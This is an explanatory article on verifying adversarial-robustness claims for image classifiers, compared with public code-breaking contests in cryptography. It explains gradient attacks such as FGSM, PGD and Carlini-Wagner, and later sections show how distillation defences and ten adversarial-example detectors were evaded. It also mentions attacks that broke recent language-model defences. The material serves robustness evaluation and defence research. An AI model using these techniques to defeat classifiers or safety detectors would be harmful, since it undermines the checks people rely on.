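# Open contests for adversarial robustness, and how claimed defences are verified

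## What a robustness claim says and why testing cannot prove it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and more recent work deals with language models. Researchers have proposed many defences, which are models or additions to models meant to withstand such inputs, but few have lasted. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most defence papers to be incorrect.

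Open contests are one response to that record. Some entrants build defences, others try to break them, and the organisers score the results. Google Brain, then a research group at Google, organised one for the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. In 2018, researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI proposed another, the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge. How much a contest can settle depends on what a robustness claim means and what evidence could support it.

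An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong output. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, noted that researchers had never agreed on a standard definition. Some use the term only for inputs that differ very slightly from ordinary ones, but the 2018 challenge needs the wider sense.

The best-known case is of the narrow kind. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, the classifier, a network named GoogLeNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%.

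Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of average size m and adds the results. An attacker who changes each pixel by ε, matching the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even when ε is tiny.

### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust has a definite meaning only if it specifies what the attacker may do. This specification is called the threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's budget deserves separate treatment.

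An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one direction of error matters. For example, a malware detector's owner worries much more about harmful programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

Attackers are usually divided by knowledge into white-box attackers, who have the model's code and parameters, and black-box attackers, who do not. Some black-box attackers can submit inputs and read back a probability for every label, others get only the label, and others cannot query the model at all. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the cryptographer Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that security should not depend on hiding the design. A defender may still keep a secret, similar to a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the model's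 answers. Fresh random noise for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtraction.

For images, the permitted changes usually form a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and under the ℓ2 norm it is straight-line distance. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats badly, but defend them as well-defined exercises, arguing that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly also fail against less restricted attackers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a challenge without the norm ball, in which attackers could submit any image that human judges unanimously labelled a bird or unanimously labelled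 a bicycle.

The remaining part of the claim is the attacker's budget of queries, computing time and money. Security researchers tend to be strict with the defender on this point. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one defence is no more robust than another just because attacks on it take ten seconds instead of one. For the same reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave their attackers large computing resources in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in 24 hours.

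A threat model also constrains the attacker. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues would not call an adversarial example outside that limit a break, though it may be useful research and may show that the defence has little practical worth.

### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model f labels correctly. Robust accuracy asks more. For an input x with true label y, let S(x) be the set of inputs that the threat model lets the attacker put in its place. Then

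robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of the minimum over x′ in S(x) of [f(x′) = y],

where the square bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. An input counts as a success only if the model gets every member of S(x) right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same construction with a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. They took the average over inputs of the maximum loss over permitted changes, and trained networks to make it small.

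The average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but the minimum is hard to find. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and if the attacker may only leave each value alone or move it one step up or down, the number of candidate images has more than 71,000 digits. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

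Testers therefore replace the minimum with an attack, a procedure A that returns one candidate A(x) from S(x). Since A(x) is only one member of the set, the model's result on it can be no worse than its result on the worst member:

[f(A(x)) = y] ≥ minimum over x′ in S(x) of [f(x′) = y].

Averaging both sides preserves the inequality, so accuracy under any actual attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack defeats the model on 40 of 100 test images, robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 60%, and it may be zero. More attacks can tighten the bound if the tester counts an image as a success only when the model withstands every attack on it.

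Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the same argument in terms of risk, where the bound is reversed because any attack gives a lower limit on the true risk. They called the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This gap can be wide. When they used a stronger attack on two defences for small colour images, the one with the higher published accuracy fell from 75% to under 10%, while the other stayed close to its original 47%.

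### How gradient attacks search

Most strong attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

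Take an image of two pixels with brightness x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. A model computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 and answers "bird" if s is positive and "bicycle" if it is negative. Here s = 0.2, so the model answers "bird", which is correct. The attacker may move each pixel by at most ε = 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the loss gradient has signs (−, +), and FGSM moves the image to (0.4, 0.5). The score drops to −0.1 and the answer becomes "bicycle". FGSM is exact for a linear model like this one, so no other permitted change lowers the score further. A tester who tried permitted changes at random would find a wrong answer only about once in sixteen attempts.

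Neural networks bend, and a direction that raises the loss at the starting image may lower it a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, therefore takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

L is again the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.

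Suppose the two-pixel model is curved, with score s = 0.1 − a − 0.5b + 20ab, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. At the start, brightening either pixel lowers the score, so FGSM brightens both by 0.1. The resulting score is 0.15, which is still "bird" and further from misclassification than the original 0.1. PGD with steps of 0.04 reaches a different point.

| Step | a | b | Score | Answer |
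|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | bird |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.072 | bird |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.020 | bird |
| 3 | 0.10 (clipped from 0.12) | −0.04 | −0.060 | bicycle |

After one step, the product term has reversed the second pixel's effect, so the attack darkens that pixel again. A tester who ran only FGSM would have recorded this image as robust.

PGD's result also depends on where it starts. If the run in the table continues, it reaches a score of −0.15, while a run from the opposite side of the square can stop at −0.05. Testers therefore usually start PGD at a random point, and careful ones repeat it from many. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss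 might still exist.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can fail because the model has no errors to find. It can also fail because the defence hides or distorts the gradients while the errors remain, which is known as gradient masking, or because the attack optimises a slightly wrong objective. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) illustrates the last problem with a three-class network in which the point of greatest loss still gets the right label. This can happen because the usual loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the true class. In an invented example, the true class has a probability of 0.36 at one point and the other two classes have 0.32 each, so the answer is right and the loss is 1.02. At another point, the true class has 0.45 and a rival has 0.54, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that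 maximises the loss would choose the first point over the second and miss the error.

These failures are why researchers stress the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. The tester chooses a fixed attack in advance and does not change it in response to the defence. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence it is meant to break. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against fixed attacks as necessary but of very limited use, since those attacks were tuned on earlier defences. Their point still applies to recent work. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 recent language-model defences in over 90% of attempts, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them.

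A robustness claim is far easier to refute than to prove. If the claim is that a model never errs within its threat model, one valid counterexample refutes it, and anyone with the model can check that counterexample by running a single input. Brown and colleagues built their proposal on this principle, so that a defence is broken by one confident mistake, meaning a wrong label given where the model could have abstained. A claim about an average, such as "46% robust accuracy", is harder to refute because an attacker has to bring the whole average down. Failed attacks do not prove either kind of claim, however many there are. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

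Researchers are badly placed to verify the robustness of their own defence alone. After months of trying to make attacks fail, they must try just as hard to make one succeed, and an honest mistake in running the attack produces the result they hope for. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of correctable errors in how the tester applied them, and that these errors are hard to catch. Mądry and colleagues tested their own networks unusually thoroughly, but still published them and invited strangers to attack them.

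### Certificates

Verification avoids the asymmetry. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) noted that engineers usually both test and verify a system, and attributed the weakness of existing defences to the lack of verification. A certificate provides that verification through a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the model's answer.

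The linear two-pixel model can be proved robust without running any attacks. Its weights are 2 and −1, so changing each pixel by at most ε can lower the score by at most 3ε. The score starts at 0.2, so no attack with ε below 0.066 can change the answer from "bird".

Large networks resist such direct calculation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods scale further, but may decline to certify an input that is in fact safe. Their own method builds a new classifier from an old one: add random Gaussian noise to the image many times, and return the label that the old classifier gives most often. If the top label has probability at least p₁ under the noise and every other label at most p₂, the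 new classifier's answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the old classifier. It finds the classifier that would suffer most from a shift of the image, given those probabilities, and shows that even this one keeps its answer within R. Since nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling, and the guarantee holds with a probability that the tester can push as close to 1 as desired.

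On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. No attack within the given radius can push accuracy below these figures.

The guarantee holds only within its threat model. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, allows each value to move by about a third of one brightness step. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the per-pixel change randomized smoothing can certify shrinks as images grow, whichever noise is chosen from a broad class of distributions. A proof about small pixel changes does not cover a slight rotation, and Carlini and colleagues add that it usually covers only the specific inputs that were certified. Cryptographers had met the same limit. In its *Status Report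 on the First Round* of the contest for a new encryption standard, the US standards institute NIST recorded that the candidate cipher DFC came with "provable" security, and that other researchers had attacked reduced versions of it using methods outside the proof's mathematical model.

### The case for a contest

A certificate for a norm ball would therefore settle little about the unrestricted attacks of the 2018 challenge, though more than an author's own tests would. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, their account of the 2017 contest, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue that a defender faces inputs from a distribution nobody knows in advance, so even the defender's own suite of attacks may miss the one that works. Proof would be ideal, but deep networks are hard to analyse. A contest tests each defence against attacks by independent teams who want to win. They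 call this "a useful intermediate form of evaluation", less conclusive than a proof but much closer to real conditions than an author's own tests.

Like other tests, a contest gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness, but the attacks are chosen by people with a reason to lower that bound. How tight it is depends on the rules. In the 2017 contest, the organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence, and the attackers had no access to the defending models. A defence could therefore do well and still fail against an attacker who had read its code.

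## Public code-breaking contests in cryptography

Cryptographers were offering prizes for broken codes about thirty years before the 2017 contest on image classifiers, and they had long argued about what an unclaimed prize proves. That depends partly on the claim. Someone who claims to have found the prime factors of a particular number can show them, and anyone can check. But a claim that a cipher (a method of encryption) is secure means that no practical attack on it exists, which others can test only by trying to find one.

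### The RSA Factoring Challenge

RSA Data Security, an American company that sold products using the RSA encryption method, opened its Factoring Challenge in March 1991. It published lists of numbers at least 100 decimal digits long and offered cash to the first people to factor them. RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard. Multiplying two large primes is trivial, but recovering them from the product can be extremely difficult (MathWorld, 2003).

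The announcement, by Kaliski (1991), in *RSA factoring challenge*, includes a mock entry in the name of the mathematician Gauss, dated 1807:

3,068,829,878,530 = 2 × 5 × 13 × 43 × 257 × 2,136,131.

A reader with a calculator can confirm it. The company checked real entries automatically and also tested whether each factor was prime. The primality test is unnecessary for a number known to be the product of exactly two primes, because it has only one pair of factors greater than 1. One multiplication is then enough to check a claim, regardless of who makes it or how they found the factors. The company kept the right to resolve competing claims, but it needed no judgement to decide whether a factorization was correct.

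The prizes favoured the smallest numbers still unfactored, because the company wanted to track the limit of what people could factor. In 2001 it raised the sums. *RSA Security announces new Factoring Challenges* (Trei, 2001) listed prizes from $10,000 for a 576-bit number to $200,000 for a 2,048-bit one. By November 2005, a team had earned $20,000 by factoring the 640-bit number, which has 193 decimal digits (MathWorld, 2005).

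Whenever someone factored a number, users learned that keys of that length were too short. They learned much less from a number that remained unfactored, because the claim that nobody can factor it is itself a security claim.

Contests on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher since the 1970s, worked the same way. DES had a 56-bit key, and RSA Laboratories offered prizes for finding a key by trying every possibility. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recounts that thousands of computers took 96 days to find the key in 1997. People disagreed at first about whether an attacker could get that much computing power. In 1998 a purpose-built machine took 56 hours, and early in 1999 the same machine and a network of computers together took half that time. By October 1999 the US standards institute NIST had stopped supporting single DES for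 many applications.

### Schneier's objections

Some companies offered a large sum to anyone who could break their product, then presented the unclaimed prize as evidence of the product's strength. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), Schneier, a cryptographer who ran the consultancy Counterpane Systems, gave three reasons to reject that inference.

Schneier's first objection was that the rules of these contests are usually unfair. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, assume that only the key is secret (Kerckhoffs's principle), and they count finding a partial weakness as a result. Many contests instead supplied an encrypted file, kept the algorithm secret and paid only for the original text. The designers of a cipher called FEAL ran such a contest in the mid-1980s, and nobody won. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, using several methods, and Schneier reports general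 agreement that it was badly flawed.

FEAL shows that a cipher can be insecure even if nobody claims the prize for breaking it. But organisers can fix unfair rules by publishing the design, giving attackers all the information they would have in a serious analysis, and rewarding partial breaks. Schneier's own team did this for its cipher Twofish, offering $10,000 for the best criticism by an outsider, with no fixed definition of a winning result.

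His complaint that the analysis is uncontrolled is harder to answer. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may have done 1,000 hours of useful work, but they may also have all tried the same thing or been incompetent. The Factoring Challenge asked entrants for their method and computing time, which helped others follow progress, but these reports came from people who had succeeded. To interpret a failure, an organiser needs the same information from people who gave up.

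Schneier's last objection concerns incentives. At $125 an hour, a conservative rate for a competent cryptanalyst in 1998, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work. A $100,000 prize pays for twenty weeks if the analyst is certain to win, but only five if the chance of winning is one in four. Analysts can instead take paid work, or study a system whose flaws would make a publishable paper. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that a successful attacker may keep quiet, because using the flaw after the product ships could pay far better. Schneier had allowed for this in his analogy of a burglar who looks round a house and decides to return when it holds something worth more than the prize.

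The incentive argument does not rule out contests that produce good work. Schneier accepted the RSA challenges as fair and useful, and thought they succeeded because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers. He also exempted NIST's contest to replace DES from his criticism, though he had an interest in it as a designer of Twofish, one of the candidates. He generally judged a system's trustworthiness by how much analysis it had received.

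### How NIST chose the AES cipher

NIST had recent evidence that private expert approval would not be enough. In 1993 the US government had announced a classified cipher, SKIPJACK, and a scheme that let officials recover the keys. To reassure critics, it asked five outside experts to examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid, who was responsible for developing the new standard at NIST, recalls that the report changed few minds. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a security failure in the key-recovery protocol. SKIPJACK itself was still considered strong for its key length when the government published it in 1998, so the panel's conclusion had held up, but outsiders had been unable to check it while the cipher was classified.

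For the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), NIST asked the public both to design the ciphers and to attack them. Its call of September 1997 required a complete specification, working code and the designers' analysis of known attacks. Of the 21 submissions, 15 were complete, and these came from designers in twelve countries. At the first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers in the audience proposed attacks while the designers were presenting. By the second, in March 1999, people had claimed attacks on LOKI97, FROG, MAGENTA, DEAL and SAFER+, none of which reached the final.

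NIST had no money to pay for outside research, so it offered the winner the honour of selection and everyone else interesting material for papers and dissertations. Smid writes that the team was far from sure this would be enough. NIST received 28 papers of comments in the first round. In the second, researchers submitted 37 papers for the final conference, and the public sent 136 sets of comments (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). This supports Schneier's view that good analysts will work without a cash prize when the target matters to them.

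The analysis was also more informative than a list of unclaimed prizes. Each of the five finalists encrypts data by repeating a transformation over multiple rounds. Analysts can attack a version with fewer rounds, then try to extend the attack towards the full cipher. Nobody reported an attack on a complete finalist, but NIST could see how many rounds analysts had managed to attack.

| Finalist | Rounds in the full cipher | Furthest reported attack |
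|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core rounds and 16 mixing rounds | 11 core rounds, with the mixing rounds removed |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 rounds |
| Rijndael | 10, 12 or 14, depending on key length | 9 rounds of the 14-round version, using 255 additional related keys |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 rounds |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 rounds, or 7 with some key-mixing steps removed |

Nechvatal and colleagues used these counts only as a first approximation of each cipher's security margin. A cipher can be secure with n rounds even if someone has broken it with n − 1. A simple or familiar design may also attract more attacks in a short review, which makes its margin look smaller than that of an unfamiliar design that fewer people have studied. Even the counts are debatable. Analysts had reached 11 of 16, 21 of 32 or 7 of 18 rounds of MARS, depending on how one treats its outer layers. Publication addressed part of Schneier's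 complaint about uncontrolled analysis by recording what people had tried, but it did not spread their effort evenly across the ciphers.

The attacks were harder to verify than a factorization. Almost all of them required more than a billion encryptions of chosen texts, and many required far more computing than anyone had. A claimed break is conclusive only if someone can carry it out or other experts can follow the proof. Nobody could run these attacks, so readers had to check the reasoning. The Twofish team had reported an attack on nine rounds of its own cipher and later explained why the attack did not work.

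NIST selected Rijndael and published the finished standard at the end of 2001. It planned to re-evaluate the standard every five years because cryptanalysts would keep finding new methods.

### The breaking of SIKE

NIST later ran a similar selection for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attackers with quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, was based on SIDH, a key-exchange method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011.

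Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes SIDH as a pair of secret walks. Two people start from the same elliptic curve, and each follows a secret route through a long series of other curves and publishes the curve they reach. Each then repeats their own route from the other person's endpoint. Both arrive at the same final curve, which they use as their shared key. The second walk requires each person to also publish some information about how their route transforms certain points. Cryptographers knew that this extra information made the attacker's problem a special case of a harder one, but for years nobody found a way to exploit it against the main design.

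In June 2021, Microsoft offered prizes for breaking two deliberately small versions of SIKE, $5,000 for the easier and $50,000 for the harder. Its *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) included a hash of each answer, a short fingerprint that anyone could use to check a proposed solution. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize after 80 days. The larger was still unclaimed when NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its selection process on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, conference slides). Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, claimed it on 22 July and published their method on 30 July.

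Their attack solved the small problem and also recovered a key from SIKEp434, the weakest version meant for real use, in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gave times of about 20 hours for the strongest version and under five minutes for the $50,000 problem. A later version of Castryck and Decru (2022), *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, reduced the time for SIKEp434 to about ten minutes. Others could check these results directly because the researchers had released their code. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, by the security company NCC Group, described rewriting the attack in different software within days.

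SIKE's design was public, and Microsoft had made its test problems easier than breaking full-strength SIKE, so unfair rules cannot explain why the prize had lasted so long. The money does not seem to have prompted the attack. According to Quanta Magazine, Decru was trying to extend SIDH for another purpose when he noticed that his approach might break it. He and Castryck then found a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Once they saw that it applied, Castryck said, the attack took one or two days.

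### What years of survival are worth

The theorem was fourteen years old when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH, so the means of breaking SIDH existed for all eleven years that it survived. Researchers had found partial results against unusual settings and against keys that a user kept fixed, but there was little warning of a total break. The sudden, late break of SIKE was unusual. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer quoted by StatNano (2022), said that serious attacks usually come soon after a proposal or build up through a series of weaker results.

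Time alone can mislead, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new cipher has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and analysts would have a 20% chance of finding such a flaw in each year of study. If the years are independent, a flawed cipher has about a 9% chance (0.8¹¹) of surviving eleven of them. By Bayes' rule, a cipher that survives that long has about an 8% chance of being flawed.

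If half of all fatal flaws lie outside the methods that analysts are using, more years of the same work will never expose them. A flawed cipher then survives eleven years with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09, or about 0.54, and the chance that a survivor is flawed is still 35%. Even after a century of such study, it would be about one in three. Extra years count for more if they bring in people with different knowledge. In an article excerpted by Hasnain, in *“Quantum-Safe” Crypto Hacked by 10-Year-Old PC*, the cryptographer Katz guessed that fewer than 50 people in the world had the background this attack needed. That is only an impression, but it suggests that the number of years or contestants may be a poor measure of how well a cipher has been searched for flaws.

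Public scrutiny eliminated the candidates SIKE and Rainbow before NIST had standardised either, so the break of SIKE does not show that open selection failed. Lily Chen, who managed NIST's cryptography group, told FedScoop that the institute had kept SIKE in the fourth round because it was promising but needed more study before NIST could trust it as a standard. Researchers broke it during that study. Ward Beullens of IBM had broken Rainbow in a weekend during the previous round. By contrast, a rule that declared a cipher secure after ten unbroken years would have passed SIDH in 2021.

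Likewise, a claim that a classifier is robust can only survive attempts to refute it, even when a contest sets a time limit for those attempts, such as the 90 days in the rules of the 2018 image challenge.

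## Published defences broken by stronger attacks, 2016 to 2018

Defences for image classifiers have usually been broken much sooner than SIDH, which withstood public study for eleven years. Often a handful of researchers broke them with no prize to win. In three episodes between 2016 and 2018, defences passed their authors' tests and then failed against better attacks, in most cases under the same threat model.

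### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method that engineers had used to compress large networks into small ones. A classifier's last layer receives one number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

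T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives each training image. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature, and resets the temperature to 1 before using it. Attackers follow gradients, so Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a network whose outputs barely change around each image should be harder to attack. For fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients. The researchers expected this effect to persist in the network's weights after the temperature was reset to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

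They tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attack changed a few pixel values, up to 112, by large amounts to produce a chosen wrong label. They tried all nine wrong labels for each of 100 images from each collection. With T = 100, the attack's success rate over the 900 attempts on each collection fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

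Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of attack might still work. But they wrote that their defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model, and they could not see how an attacker who knew about distillation would exploit it.

They found that the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and took this as evidence of a smoother model. The result now looks like a warning sign, because their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so the gradients were close to being rounded to zero.

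*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) explained how defensive distillation changes a network's outputs. Training at temperature 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down, so the softmax saturates, giving almost all the probability to one class.

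If the top logit in an ordinary two-class network leads the other by 5, the losing class has a probability of about 0.7%, and its gradient is easy to compute. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, the lead becomes 500 and the probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that a 32-bit float can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for both the probability and its gradient, and an attack that follows this gradient never changes the image. The image may still be no safer than before, because any small change to the pixels that erases the ordinary network's lead of 5 also erases the distilled network's lead of 500.

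The attack that Papernot and colleagues ran on their distilled networks used these saturated outputs. An earlier version avoided the rounding by using the logits directly, but it failed because it weighted all logit changes equally, a flaw that larger logits made worse. Moving an unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has no visible effect on the output, while moving the leading class's logit from 10 to 0 can change the answer.

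Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, and made two smaller changes. Their attack then made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. They cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

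### A loss function that avoids the softmax

A more general attack followed in August. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the nearest image x′ that the model would label as a target class t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x′) stands for the logits. The inner difference is how far the target class's logit falls below the highest logit among the other classes. In the example above it starts at 500, and any pixel change that narrows the gap lowers the loss immediately, because the loss does not use the softmax. Once the target leads by κ, the loss stops falling and the search focuses on bringing the image closer to the original. The constant c sets the balance between these two aims, and the attacker finds it by binary search.

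The choice of loss also affected attacks on undefended networks. On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the same difference was computed from logits, and 44% to 74% of the time when it was computed from probabilities, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within their valid range.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks also succeeded 100% of the time on distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for all three distance measures they tried. The original defence had measured distance by the number of changed pixels. By that measure, the attack had to change 19 pixels on average to reach a random target class on MNIST, compared with 16 for an ordinary network. Distillation also raised the average ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image still shifts each value by less than three brightness steps.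 The distillation temperature, which had seemed to control the defence's strength, had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. They attacked an ordinary network, raising κ so that the network gave wrong answers with high confidence. At κ = 40, all the resulting images also fooled the distilled network, whereas κ = 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks. They concluded that any successful defence has to stop this transfer, because otherwise an attacker can make the images on a model that is easier to attack.

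On 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel replied in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also withstood FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. Carlini and Wagner agreed that this attack failed even after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why, but other attacks still broke the defence. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method, discussed gradient masking and proposed a revised version. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) notes that the revision kept the practical advantage of not requiring the defender to generate adversarial examples for training.

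### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

By 2017 several groups had turned to detecting adversarial images and rejecting them, which seemed easier than labelling them correctly. This approach assumes that adversarial images differ from natural ones in some way that an attacker cannot remove. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and broke all of them.

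Three of the detectors used a network trained to separate natural images from adversarial ones. Another three used principal component analysis, which re-expresses data as components ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. Two applied other statistical tests, and the last two checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same after blurring the image or making random changes to the network.

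Carlini and Wagner considered three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that a detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how the defender had trained it but could not see the trained detector or its exact training data. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. For example, a network that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of images made with simple older attacks. It caught 81% of those made with the 2016 attack and also rejected 28% of natural images.

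Some detectors worked against attackers who did not know about them. One approach gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images and trained it on examples. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of images made by such an attacker. But the defended classifier is still a neural network, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly. They succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

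A separate detector D needs one more step, because the attacker has to fool it and the classifier together. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function with N + 1 classes. The first N scores are the classifier's logits, and the last is

(Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ,

where Z_D is positive when the detector considers the image adversarial. If the largest classifier logit is positive, the last score wins exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An image that receives one of the first N labels has therefore passed the detector as well, and the 2016 attack can search for it without modification. This worked on every MNIST image. The same method defeated the inner-layer detector on CIFAR-10, with an average distance 34% greater than before but no visible difference from the originals.

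Attackers also did not need access to the detector. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, built a defended model from each half, and attacked one model with adversarial images made on the other. For the extra-class defence, 98% of the images transferred, the same rate as without a defence.

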